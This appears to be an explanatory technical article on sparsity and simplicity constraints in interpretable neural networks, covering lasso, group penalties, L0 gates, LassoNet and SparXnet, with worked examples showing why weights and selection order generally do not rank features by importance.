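# Sparsity and simplicity constraints in interpretable neural networks, and why they do not rank features by importance

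## Sparsity, simplicity and importance defined

Researchers impose sparsity and simplicity constraints on a neural network, usually during training, so that people can understand what it computes. A sparsity constraint makes the network use few inputs, few connections or few active units. A simplicity constraint keeps its computation short enough to follow. Both reduce the number of things a reader has to examine, but they generally do not rank the remaining features by importance, although readers often assume they do. Explaining why requires careful definitions, because researchers use "sparse", "simple" and "important" in several senses each.

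### Networks and their explanations

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers that training adjusts), adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The results are the layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its input. Here is a complete network with two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

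h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The output y is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is called XOR, short for "exclusive or". The network computes it with six weights and one constant. A large language model has billions of weights but is made of similar kinds of parts. A feature is any quantity that a network uses, whether an input variable such as a, or a unit or direction in the internal activations, such as h₁.

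People can understand a network with six weights unaided, but larger networks need explaining. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces the demand for explanations to a mismatch between the score that training improves and what people want from the model in use. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The data supported this, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. An explanation that shows how the model uses asthma helps with debugging, because it lets someone find this fault. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adds two more uses for explanations, which are monitoring and steering a system already in operation. Lipton's strictest standard is simulation,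 which requires that a person can take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time.

These purposes require different kinds of explanation. Simulating a network requires all of its parts, but their order matters little. Someone with an afternoon to find a bug needs to know where to look first, which a list of parts alone doesn't show.

### Sparsity

Write θ for the list of a network's weights. Its support is the set of entries that are not zero. The two standard sparsity penalties add a cost to the training loss:

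L0 penalty: λ‖θ‖₀ = λ × (number of entries θⱼ that are not zero)

L1 penalty: λ‖θ‖₁ = λ × (sum of the absolute values |θⱼ|)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A single weight shows how the L1 and L0 penalties differ. Suppose the data alone would put the weight at v, moving it to w adds ½(v − w)² to the loss, and λ is 1. Under the L1 penalty, the best w is one unit closer to zero than v, or zero if v is within one unit of it, so a weight of 5 becomes 4 and a weight of 1 becomes 0. The L0 penalty is 1 for any nonzero weight. A weight of 5 stays at 5, because setting it to zero would add 12.5 to the loss and remove a penalty of only 1. A weight of 1 becomes 0, because that adds only ½ to the loss and removes the same penalty. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) note that L0 induces no shrinkage, while L1 produces zeros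 by shrinking every weight.

L0 is closer to what most people mean by sparse, but it is hard to minimise. The count jumps when a weight reaches zero, so it gives training no useful gradient, and there are 2ⁿ possible choices of which of n weights are nonzero. Louizos and colleagues make L0 trainable by multiplying each weight by a random gate, clipped so that it can be exactly 0, and penalising the probability that the gate is open. The older and more common approach is to use L1 instead. Linear regression with an L1 penalty is known as the lasso, and much of the work on sparse networks derives from it.

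The same penalties can be applied to weights or to activations, and the results are not interchangeable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with sparse weights on Python code. Within each training step, they zeroed all but the largest entries of every weight matrix, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections. As a separate constraint, they kept only about 1 in 4 activations non-zero. After training, the same weights are zero for every input, but which activations are zero depends on the input. In the XOR network, for example, all six weights are non-zero, but neither hidden unit is active when both inputs are 0, only h₁ is active when exactly one input is 1, and both are active when both inputs are 1.

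Sparse autoencoders impose much stronger activation sparsity. They learn to reconstruct a network's activations from a few active units of a large dictionary. Researchers usually use them because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts in its activations than it has units.

Sparsity of inputs generally does not follow from sparse weights, because an input can act through several paths, as *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (2026) points out. If training deletes only the weight from a to h₂ in the XOR network, a still reaches the output through h₁. To drop a, training must set both of its outgoing weights to zero, so methods that select inputs have to treat all the weights of one input as a group.

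Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2012), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, make a related distinction between parameter sparsity and practical sparsity in regression models that include products of variables. Parameter sparsity is the number of non-zero coefficients. Practical sparsity is the number of variables that someone must measure to make a new prediction, which is the count that matters to anyone paying for the laboratory work. They compared two methods for classifying olive oils by region from the concentrations of eight fatty acids. With five non-zero coefficients each, one method required measuring four of the acids on average and the other required six.

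### Simplicity

A computation is simple if it takes few steps to carry out or few symbols to describe. It can be simple in one sense but not the other. Lipton notes that the simulation standard splits into the total size of a model and the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions on the way to each answer can contain 1,023 questions in all, but any single prediction uses only ten. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sets the stricter requirement that a person should be able to inspect the entire model at once, and limits the depth of its trees accordingly. Lipton concedes that how much a person can reasonably inspect is a matter of judgement. He also argues that no class of model is simple by nature, because a linear model with enough variables can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

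Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities it posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that these measures may rank explanations differently. Counting entities is the crudest measure because a very complicated entity counts the same as a trivial one.

Sparsity is itself a count of entities, so it is natural to ask whether the sparsest description is also the shortest. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, worked this out for sparse autoencoders. To send someone the active units for one token (a word or piece of a word), you send each active unit's value, at B bits, and its address in a dictionary of D units, at log₂ D bits. With L0 active units the description length is therefore at most about

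L0 × (B + log₂ D)

An open-source autoencoder for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 65 of its 25,000 units active per token. Describing a token takes 1,405 bits, counting 7 bits for each active unit's value and the bits needed to identify the unit. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. Some sparsity therefore shortens the description considerably, although the autoencoder loses a little of the signal, so the comparison slightly overstates the saving.

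At the limit of sparsity, the dictionary has one entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one unit is active for any passage, but identifying it takes about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the total as 13,993 bits, which looks like a slip, because it is 7 times 1,999, while their formula calls for 7 plus 1,999, or about 2,006. Even with the corrected total, this code is longer than the moderately sparse one. It is also useless as an explanation, since it amounts to a lookup table of everything the network might read.

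None of these counts measures understanding directly. Gao and colleagues score their models by the number of connections in a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour on one task when the researchers freeze everything else at its average value. They call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. To check that a person could explain what the circuits did, they spent about a researcher-day on each of three.

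### Importance

Sparsity and simplicity are properties of a whole model or explanation, while importance is a property of a single feature. Calling a feature important means little until someone specifies which quantity they are measuring and how they remove the feature.

The cheapest measure skips the removal and reads off the size of the weight:

weight size of feature i = |wᵢ|

Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, describe procedures for linear models that repeatedly discard the input with the smallest |wᵢ|. The other main measures need a function u(S), which gives the value of some behaviour, such as accuracy, when the model has only the features in the set S. Write D for the full set of features. Then

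ablation effect of feature i = u(D) − u(D without i)

Ablation in the narrow sense replaces a unit's activation with zero or its average. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes two other common ways to remove a feature when it is an input variable. Permutation importance shuffles the feature's values among the examples, and leave-one-covariate-out retrains the model without the feature. One can also measure what the feature achieves alone, u({i}) − u(∅).

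The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. It averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could join the model. With d features in all,

φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ [u(S with i) − u(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. The values add up to the total, u(D) − u(∅). An exact calculation has to look at all 2ᵈ sets, so in practice people estimate it from samples. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fit 26 published methods into this scheme, which differ in how they remove features, what u records and how they summarise the result. With so many choices open, rankings from different methods often disagree.

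They agree completely on the following case. Let a and b now be independent quantities with mean 0 and variance 1, and compare two models:

y = 5a + b

y = a + 5b

Both models have the support {a, b}, an L0 count of 2 and an L1 sum of 6, so each penalty is the same for both, but their importance rankings are opposite. In the first model, the weights of a and b are 5 and 1. If u is minus the mean squared error, fixing a at its average lowers u by 25, and fixing b lowers it by 1. Because the two effects add, using each feature alone raises u by the same amounts, and the Shapley values are also 25 and 1. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) discusses a proposed axiom that a feature's importance in a linear model should equal its squared coefficient, which again gives 25 and 1. In the second model, all these values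 are swapped between a and b.

In this example, the weights of the sparse linear model do rank the features by importance, because the inputs have equal variances. If a is recorded in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger and the first model becomes y = 0.5a′ + b. Now b has the larger weight, although fixing a′ still increases the error by 25. Any ranking by weight therefore depends on the scale of the inputs, and the support gives no ranking. Covert and colleagues describe feature selection as a coarse kind of attribution in which importance takes only two values, in or out. But Guyon and Elisseeff observe that a subset chosen for prediction may exclude relevant variables because others already carry the same information.

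For the XOR function, three measures of importance give different values for the same feature. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and let u(S) be the information, in bits, that the features in S give about y = a XOR b. Knowing only a or only b leaves y equally likely to be 0 or 1, so u({a}) and u({b}) are both 0. Knowing both determines y, so u({a, b}) is 1. Each feature therefore has a value of 0 alone but an ablation effect of 1 bit, because removing it from the pair loses all the information about y. Its Shapley value is ½ bit, the average of the 0 bits it contributes when it joins first and the 1 bit it contributes when it joins second.

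So a feature's importance is 1, 0 or ½ depending on the formula, and the two features tie under every formula. Breaking the tie would not help, because an importance hierarchy, an arrangement from most to least important, should keep the best features wherever the list is cut. If this list is cut after the first feature, the one that remains provides 0 bits of information about y, whichever it is. Guyon and Elisseeff use a version of the same example, with clusters of points at the four corners of a square, to warn against screening variables one at a time, which would discard both. Testing whether each variable belongs in the set of important variables works better. Reyero Lobo and colleagues count a variable as important if it still carries information about y once all the other variables are known. Both a and b pass this test, but it does not rank them.

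### Three meanings of "hierarchy"

The word "hierarchy" is common in this literature, and in work on sparse autoencoders it usually means levels of abstraction rather than an order of importance. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of "comma" and "punctuation mark". The narrower feature appears only when the broader one does, because every comma is a punctuation mark. This implication does not determine whether a language model would predict worse without its comma feature or without its punctuation feature. That depends on the text and on how the model uses each feature.

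Statisticians mean something else again. In their usage a model is hierarchical if a variable may act in combination with others only when it also acts by itself. Bien and colleagues call the rule strong if both variables in a product must have their own linear terms, and weak if one of them is enough. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, carried the idea over to neural networks. Their model adds a direct linear connection, with weight θⱼ for input j, to an ordinary network, and requires that

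|Wⱼₖ| ≤ M|θⱼ|

for every weight Wⱼₖ from input j into the first hidden layer, with M a constant that the user sets. If θⱼ is zero, all of those weights are zero too and the input drops out entirely. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) states the rule in the same way: an input may act non-linearly only while its linear weight is active.

The constraint is only loosely linked to importance. It allows more non-linearity for inputs with larger linear weights, but whether a function obeys the rule can depend on how its inputs are coded. If the bits are coded as 0 and 1, XOR equals a + b − 2ab, which has both linear terms and so obeys even the strong rule. Coding the same bits as −1 and 1 turns XOR into (1 − a′b′)/2, which has no linear terms and breaks the rule, although y still depends on the two bits in the same way.

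## Networks that use few input features

Several training methods drop inputs from a network by pushing all of their outgoing weights toward zero. They differ in how they choose the inputs to drop and in whether the weights reach exactly zero.

### The lasso and the group penalty

The lasso fits a linear prediction θᵀx, the sum of the products θⱼxⱼ, by minimising

½ × average of (y − θᵀx)² + λ‖θ‖₁

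One way to solve this is to alternate two steps. The first moves the coefficients slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error. The second applies soft-thresholding to each coefficient:

S_λ(v) = sign(v) × max(|v| − λ, 0)

This is the same shrinkage as in the single-weight example above, except that the threshold here is λ times the step size. The residual is the part of y that the model leaves unexplained. If the inputs have mean 0, the algorithm converges to a solution where every input with a zero coefficient has a covariance with the residual of at most λ in absolute value.

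This rule can pick a wrong input. Suppose y = a + b, where a and b are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A third input, c = 0.6a + 0.6b + noise, is not used to produce y. With only a and b as inputs, the lasso shrinks both coefficients to 1 − λ, which leaves a residual of λ(a + b). The covariance of c with that residual is 1.2λ, which exceeds the limit of λ, so the lasso must also include c when it is available. The lasso does not select exactly {a, b} for any value of λ, even with unlimited data.

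In 2006, Zhao and Yu identified the general condition under which the lasso recovers the true support. Roughly, the relevant inputs must not predict any irrelevant input too well. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) equates feature learning in the lasso with this ability to recover the support.

In a neural network, soft-thresholding treats each of an input's first-layer weights separately. With λ = 1 it turns outgoing weights of 3 and 0.5 into 2 and 0, so the network loses a connection but keeps the input. As *A least distance estimator for a multivariate regression model* (2024) recounts, researchers brought the group lasso to neural networks in 2015 and 2017 to deal with this. It penalises the length of each input's whole list of first-layer weights Wⱼ:

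λ × Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖, where ‖Wⱼ‖ = √(Σₖ Wⱼₖ²)

The thresholding step now multiplies the whole list of weights Wⱼ by max(0, 1 − λ/‖Wⱼ‖). The weights 3 and 0.5 have length 3.04, so with λ = 1 they shrink to about 2.01 and 0.34. If the length is λ or less, all the weights become zero and the network no longer uses that input. Later layers need no penalty to remove inputs, because an input can reach them only through the first layer.

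### Trainable gates

The group penalty still shrinks the weights it keeps. The L0 gates of Louizos and colleagues avoid that by penalising only whether a gate is open. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the recipe. For each gate, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β)

z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constants γ, slightly below 0, and ζ, slightly above 1, stretch that range. Clipping then restores the range from 0 to 1, so any value below 0 becomes exactly 0. Training adjusts α, while β, γ and ζ stay fixed.

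With β = 2/3, γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and α = 1, the gate is fully closed in about 17% of draws, fully open in another 17%, and partly open in the rest. Lowering α to 0.05 raises the share of closed draws to about 80%. The probability that a gate is not closed is a smooth function of α, as *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (2024) shows from the distribution of the draws, so training can follow that probability's gradient.

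The randomness is used only for training, and users eventually replace it with a fixed value for each gate. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026), which models how materials respond to load, removes the randomness after the first training pass.

Gates on individual weights remove some connections, but to select inputs, a gate has to multiply the input itself. The STG method does this with a related kind of random gate. Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on 18 datasets in *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection*. Some gate probabilities became small, but none reached exactly 0, so every input still contributed to the output. The user can discard inputs whose gate probabilities fall below a cut-off. This changes the trained network slightly, so the user then has to check that it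 still works.

### LassoNet

LassoNet needs no cut-off, because its zeros are exact. With the direct linear path, or skip connection, that Lemhadri and colleagues add to an ordinary network g_W, the model is

f(x) = θᵀx + g_W(x)

Training then minimises

L(θ, W) + λ‖θ‖₁, subject to |Wⱼₖ| ≤ M|θⱼ| for every j and k

where L is the loss on the training data and the constraint is the one given earlier. The penalty falls only on the skip weights, one per input, just as in the lasso, and the constraint passes each zero on to the first layer.

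The constant M sets how far the network may depart from a linear model. With M = 0, all the first-layer weights are zero and LassoNet reduces to the lasso. As M grows towards infinity, even a tiny skip weight allows first-layer weights of any size, so LassoNet becomes an ordinary unregularised network. Lemhadri and colleagues use M = 10 by default, which they found to work well on a variety of datasets.

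Each training step has two parts. An ordinary gradient step moves all the weights, and then a procedure called Hier-Prox restores the constraint and applies the penalty. Hier-Prox handles each input separately. If the gradient step has left the skip weight at v and the first-layer weights at uₖ, it finds the b and wₖ that minimise

½(v − b)² + ½Σₖ(uₖ − wₖ)² + λ|b|, subject to |wₖ| ≤ M|b|

where λ again includes the step size. The problem is not convex, so in general a solver could get stuck, but sorting the weights gives the exact answer. For each m from 0 upwards, compute

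c_m = M/(1 + mM²) × S_λ(|v| + M × sum of the m largest |uₖ|)

The procedure stops at the m for which the m largest |uₖ| are at least c_m and the others are at most c_m. It then shrinks every first-layer weight whose size exceeds c_m to size c_m, and sets the size of the skip weight to c_m/M.

For example, suppose M = 1, λ = 1, the skip weight is 0.5, and the first-layer weights are 3 and 0.2. Soft-thresholding alone would remove the skip weight, since 0.5 is less than 1. Hier-Prox stops at m = 1 with c₁ = ½ × (3.5 − 1) = 1.25, which raises the skip weight to 1.25 and changes the first-layer weights to 1.25 and 0.2. If the first-layer weights had been 0.3 and 0.2, all three weights would have become zero. In general, the step removes an input exactly when |v| + M × Σₖ|uₖ| is no more than λ. An input with a weak linear effect can therefore stay in the network if the non-linear part uses it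 heavily enough.

LassoNet training begins with the full network and no sparsity. It then raises λ by a small factor, trains for some epochs from the current weights, counts the inputs that remain, and repeats until none remain. This gives a regularisation path, a series of models with fewer and fewer inputs. Software for the lasso usually goes from sparse to dense instead. Lemhadri and colleagues tried both directions on the Boston housing data and found that starting sparse left LassoNet in poor local minima. The order in which inputs drop out is not a reliable ranking of their importance, since even the ordinary lasso makes errors along its path.

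Lemhadri and colleagues reported that finding LassoNet's whole regularization path takes essentially as much computation as training a single model. Atashgahi and colleagues, however, estimated that LassoNet needed about 370 trillion arithmetic operations on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, compared with 62 trillion for selecting inputs with an ordinary dense network.

### How well LassoNet selects

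Lemhadri and colleagues' motivating example is a dataset of 77 protein levels in the brains of mice, with eight classes to tell apart. They report that about 35 proteins are enough for maximal accuracy, and that about 20% of the features capture 70% of the signal. But in their results table, a new network trained on 50 selected proteins classified 95.8% of the test cases correctly, compared with 99.0% for one that used all 77. A tree-based classifier reached 99.7% with either set. So whether a small set is enough depends partly on the model that uses it.

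LassoNet was tested on the Boston housing data with 13 columns of random noise added to the 13 real predictors of house prices. It reached its lowest test error with 13 inputs. This is a good result, but those inputs included one noise column and left out one real predictor. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, note that an earlier version of the LassoNet work found 11 real predictors and 2 noise columns.

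LassoNet beat or tied three other selection methods on all six benchmark datasets when 50 inputs were selected from each and a neural network was the classifier. The comparison by Atashgahi and colleagues is more useful because they were testing a rival method. They selected 100 inputs, trained a separate classifier on them, and found LassoNet best on 10 of 18 datasets and their own method best on 7. Some gaps were large, with LassoNet 24 percentage points ahead on a lymphoma dataset and 9 points behind on MNIST.

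Chance correlations are also most worrying in the small biological datasets. *Adversarial LassoNet* argues that, with many inputs and few examples, LassoNet tends to favour inputs that correlate with the answer in the training data only by chance. LassoNet gives no p-values or other measure of statistical significance, and Lemhadri and colleagues advise users to check its selections with hypothesis tests or expert knowledge. *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* tries to include a LassoNet-style selection step in a statistical inference procedure.

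The inputs can also be features computed from the raw measurements. *Sparse POD Mode Selection and Manifold Dimensionality Reduction with Neural Networks* (2026) uses LassoNet to choose among modes (patterns computed beforehand from the data) while training the network that reconstructs the data from them. In images, a single pixel often means little, so Lemhadri and colleagues suggest selecting learned visual filters or hidden units instead.

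### SparXnet

LassoNet limits which inputs the network uses but lets it combine them in any way, so a model with ten inputs can still be very hard to follow. SparXnet, from Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, restricts the combination too. It has K units. Each is meant to pick a single input and pass it through its own one-dimensional function fₖ, which is itself a small neural network. The output is a weighted sum:

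F(x) = β + Σₖ θₖ fₖ(Σᵤ Wₖᵤ xᵤ)

The selection weights come from a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

Wₖᵤ = exp(wₖᵤ/τ) / Σᵥ exp(wₖᵥ/τ)

As the temperature τ falls, the weights go from nearly equal to almost entirely on the input with the largest w. In their synthetic test, Ledent and Liu start with a high temperature, so that a unit does not settle on a wrong input early, and gradually lower it to 1% of its starting value. A reader can then plot each fₖ as a curve and see, for instance, the blood pressure above which the predicted risk rises.

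Softmax weights are never exactly zero. In a test with one real input and two noise inputs, the real input got a weight of 0.9999995 and each noise input got less than 0.000001. Weights that small are effectively zero for most purposes, but unselected inputs can still have a tiny effect until someone rounds the weights.

Ledent and Liu also acknowledge that a unit may end up using more than one input, which they say can improve accuracy but reduce interpretability. If every unit uses only one input, a SparXnet has no interactions between inputs, so it can't compute XOR. For any sum f₁(a) + f₂(b), the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as those at (0,1) and (1,0), but for XOR these totals are 0 and 2. A single unit that gives both inputs weight ½ can compute XOR with a function that is 0 at 0, 1 at ½ and 0 again at 1.

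The guarantee in the title is a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the trained model can be on new data than the best model of the same form. Suppose no fₖ has a slope steeper than R, the weights θₖ have a bounded total size, and the inputs and the loss are bounded too. Then, with n examples and d available inputs, the excess loss is at most of the order of

R × √(K × log(d + R + 1)/n) × log n

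The number of examples needed grows in proportion to K, apart from logarithmic factors. It grows only with the logarithm of d, so going from 100 available inputs to 10,000 roughly doubles it. The size of the networks that compute the fₖ doesn't affect this number, because functions of one variable with a limited slope are a small class however one represents them.

The bound describes how the error scales, but its constants are too large to certify a particular model of ordinary size. With 1,000 examples, ten available inputs, K = 5 and every other constant set to 1, the main term of the full formula is about 1,000, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound also applies only to prediction, so a model could satisfy it while using the wrong inputs.

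In experiments with one real input and two to five noise inputs, SparXnet selected the real one every time. With two noise inputs, its test error was 0.0048, compared with 0.0327 for an ordinary network and 0.1182 for the lasso. In a harder test, five of ten inputs were real, and SparXnet usually recovered at least as many of them as the lasso did. It fell slightly behind when it had eight units, which Ledent and Liu attribute to several units selecting the same input. The number of units, K, is therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs selected.

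In Ledent and Liu's own results, SparXnet ranked in the top three of six models on five of six real datasets, although they say it did so on all six. On the heart disease dataset it came fourth, with an AUC (a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.853, while plain logistic regression reached 0.945.

### When training finds the true support

Selection consistency is the strongest guarantee one could want. When y depends on only some of the inputs, a method is selection-consistent if the probability that it returns exactly those inputs approaches 1 as the number of examples grows.

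Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer and the tanh activation function. Their later paper, the one on analytic networks, extends it to deep ones. The method trains twice. The first pass uses the ordinary group penalty and gives each input a provisional length ‖Ŵⱼ‖. The second pass divides each input's penalty by a power of that length:

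ζ × Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖ / ‖Ŵⱼ‖^γ

where ζ and γ are positive constants that the user sets. With γ = 2, an input with provisional length 0.1 faces 100 times the standard penalty, and one with length 2 faces a quarter of it. The proof shows that, as data accumulate, the provisional lengths of irrelevant inputs shrink towards zero while those of relevant inputs do not. In the second pass the penalty on an irrelevant input therefore grows without limit, until keeping it can no longer pay.

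The theorem does not need Zhao and Yu's condition on correlations, so an input like c in the lasso example is no obstacle. It does need the following:

- A network of the chosen form and size generated the data, apart from random noise, and its weights lie within known bounds.
- The network's size stays fixed while the number of examples grows.
- The activation functions are analytic, which means smooth enough to equal their own power series. Tanh qualifies, but max(0, x), known as ReLU, has a kink and does not.
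- The inputs have a continuous density that is positive everywhere on their range. This rules out perfectly correlated inputs, and also yes-or-no inputs.
- Training finds the best possible weights for the penalised objective, which gradient descent on a deep network does not promise.

The conditions in Dinh and Ho's simulation were fairly favorable for a tanh-type guarantee. A network with three hidden layers generated the data from 10 of 50 inputs, and each of the 100 datasets had 5,000 examples. The two-pass method found exactly the right inputs in 63 datasets, while the ordinary group penalty never did. Except in one failed run, the group penalty kept all the relevant inputs but could not remove the irrelevant ones. The two-pass method sometimes made the opposite mistake of dropping a relevant input.

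Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid gradient descent altogether when selecting inputs, and their theory covers ReLU networks. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the method computes the matrix

A = average of y × (xxᵀ − I)

The entry of the matrix A for inputs i and j estimates the second derivative of y with respect to those inputs, so an irrelevant input has a row of zeros. For y = x₁², the first diagonal entry is 2. For y = x₁x₂, the diagonal is zero and the entry for the two inputs is 1. The method takes the leading eigenvectors of A and keeps the inputs whose weights in them are large enough.

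Du and colleagues prove that this method is selection-consistent when the number of examples is at least of the order of p², where p is the number of available inputs. That is a lot of data when the inputs are thousands of genes. First screening the inputs to keep those with the largest diagonal entries lowers the requirement to the order of s log p, where s is the number of relevant inputs.

Both versions use only curvature. For y = x₁ the matrix is zero, so the method cannot detect an input whose effect is purely linear. The screening step would also discard x₁ and x₂ when y = x₁x₂, and the theorem excludes that case by assuming that y curves in each relevant input separately. The method also requires knowing or estimating the input distribution, which is easy for normal variables and harder otherwise.

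Du and colleagues note that strong guarantees are hard to obtain for LassoNet because it uses gradient descent on a non-convex problem. In their simulations with five relevant inputs, LassoNet was nearly perfect when y was a combination of squares, but did markedly worse when y included products of functions of different inputs. With 2,000 examples, its performance also fell on four of the five test functions as the number of available inputs rose from 200 to 1,000. Du and colleagues used the default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have helped.

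An example with real data suggests how far ordinary use is from these conditions. Du and colleagues searched 377 genetic variants from 755 people in an Alzheimer's disease study for those that predict a cognitive test score. Their method and LassoNet each selected 24 variants, with only two in common. The ordinary lasso selected 27, none of which their method had chosen. The true support is unknown, and several variants may carry the same information, but at most one of these lists can match it exactly.

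### Why the coefficients do not rank the inputs

Du and colleagues give a reason not to rank inputs by the sizes of their weights, even when a method has found the right inputs. Multiplying the first-layer weights by any invertible matrix leaves the predictions the same if the rest of the model undoes the multiplication. This can change the sizes of the weights, but it doesn't change which inputs have non-zero weights, which is why a method can hope to recover that set of inputs.

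With ReLU units a simple rescaling is enough:

max(0, a) + max(0, b) = max(0, a) + 0.1 × max(0, 10b)

On the left, both inputs have a first-layer weight of 1. On the right, b has a weight ten times that of a, but the network computes the same function. A group penalty on the first layer does not remove this ambiguity, because training can always lower the penalty by shrinking first-layer weights and enlarging later ones.

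In LassoNet the natural number to sort by is |θⱼ|, since it decides whether an input stays. But |θⱼ| only caps the first-layer weights, and an input may use all of its allowance or none of it. Take M = 10 and let a and b be independent standard normal variables in the model

f = a + 0.5b + max(0, 5b) + max(0, −5b)

The skip weights are 1 for a and 0.5 for b, and the first-layer weights of b are exactly at their limit of 5. Sorting by skip weight puts a first, but fixing b at its average changes the output by a mean square of 25.25, compared with 1 for a, because the last two terms add up to 5|b|. The constraint does not limit later layers, so they could increase the effect of b further without any change in θ. Hier-Prox also makes the skip weight a less reliable measure of importance, because it can raise the weight simply to allow more non-linear use of a feature, as it did in the small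 case above.

Lemhadri and colleagues trained LassoNet to tell the digit 6 from the digit 5 and took the model with 220 active pixels. To find which pixels mattered most, they set each one to full brightness and recorded the average rise in the predicted probability of a 6, rather than using θ. The pixels at the bottom left of the 6 produced the largest rises. This method measures importance by intervention after the features have been selected, and it would work equally well on a network that had not been made sparse.

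SparXnet looks more promising, because each unit has one weight θₖ and no interactions get in the way. Ledent and Liu do read the weights as importance. On data about loan applicants they report 0.1294 for age, 0.1144 for length of employment and 0.0883 for the loan as a percentage of income. But for any positive constant c,

θₖ × fₖ = (cθₖ) × (fₖ/c)

Halving the weight for age to 0.0647 and doubling its function moves age from first place to third but leaves every prediction unchanged. The model as Ledent and Liu define it does not fix this scale, because its limits on the slope of each function and the total size of the weights still allow such changes. Rescaling each fₖ to have variance 1 over the data would fix the scale. |θₖ| would then be the standard deviation of that unit's contribution, and the features could be sorted by it as long as no two units share an input.

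Even the selection of features was less stable than a reader might assume from three weights reported to four decimal places. The published paper lists "loan in rate", apparently the loan's interest rate, among the unimportant features. The extended version, which also uses six units and reports the same AUC of 0.82, names the interest rate and the applicant's income as the most notable features.

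## Why the order of selection is not an order of importance

The lasso also orders features in a way that does not depend on the final sizes of their coefficients. When the penalty λ is high enough, every coefficient is zero, and as λ falls, features enter the model one by one. Many people read this regularisation path as a ranking. Su (2017), in *When Is the First Spurious Variable Selected by Sequential Regression Procedures?*, describes the routine of ranking variables by when they enter, choosing a cutoff and discarding everything after it. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) states the underlying expectation that important features get non-zero coefficients while the penalty is still high.

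Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) apply the same reading to features inside a neural network in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They fitted sparse linear models to the internal activations of image classifiers, and in an appendix they suggest informally that features that enter earlier are more useful for accuracy. The early features in their examples also seemed closer in meaning to the relevant class. They judged this from visualisations of the features, not by removing features and measuring what the model lost.

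### Where the reading is correct

Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Statisticians call this an orthonormal design. The squared error then splits into a separate term for each feature, and the lasso solution is

θⱼ = S_λ(vⱼ), where vⱼ is the covariance of feature j with y

and S_λ is soft-thresholding, as before. Here vⱼ is also the coefficient that ordinary least squares would give. Feature j enters when λ falls to |vⱼ|, so the features enter in order of their estimated effects. Removing feature j from the least-squares model raises the mean squared error by vⱼ², so ablation gives the same order. In the earlier model y = 5a + b, with its ablation effects of 25 and 1, a enters at λ = 5 and b at λ = 1. Wherever someone cuts this list, the features above the cut are the best set of that size, so the path really is an importance hierarchy.

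The equal variances matter because the scale of the inputs affects both the order of entry and the sizes of the weights. Wong and colleagues standardise their features, which removes this problem but does not change the correlations between features.

### An irrelevant feature that enters first

When features are correlated, an irrelevant one can be selected first, as in the earlier example with y = a + b and c = 0.6a + 0.6b + noise. Giving the noise a variance of 0.28 brings the variance of c to 1, so all three features are on the same scale.

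Before anything has entered, the residual is y itself. The covariance of c with y is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while a and b each have a covariance of 1.0. So c enters first, at λ = 1.2. With unlimited data, the rest of the path is as follows:

| λ | Coefficient of a | Coefficient of b | Coefficient of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
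| 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

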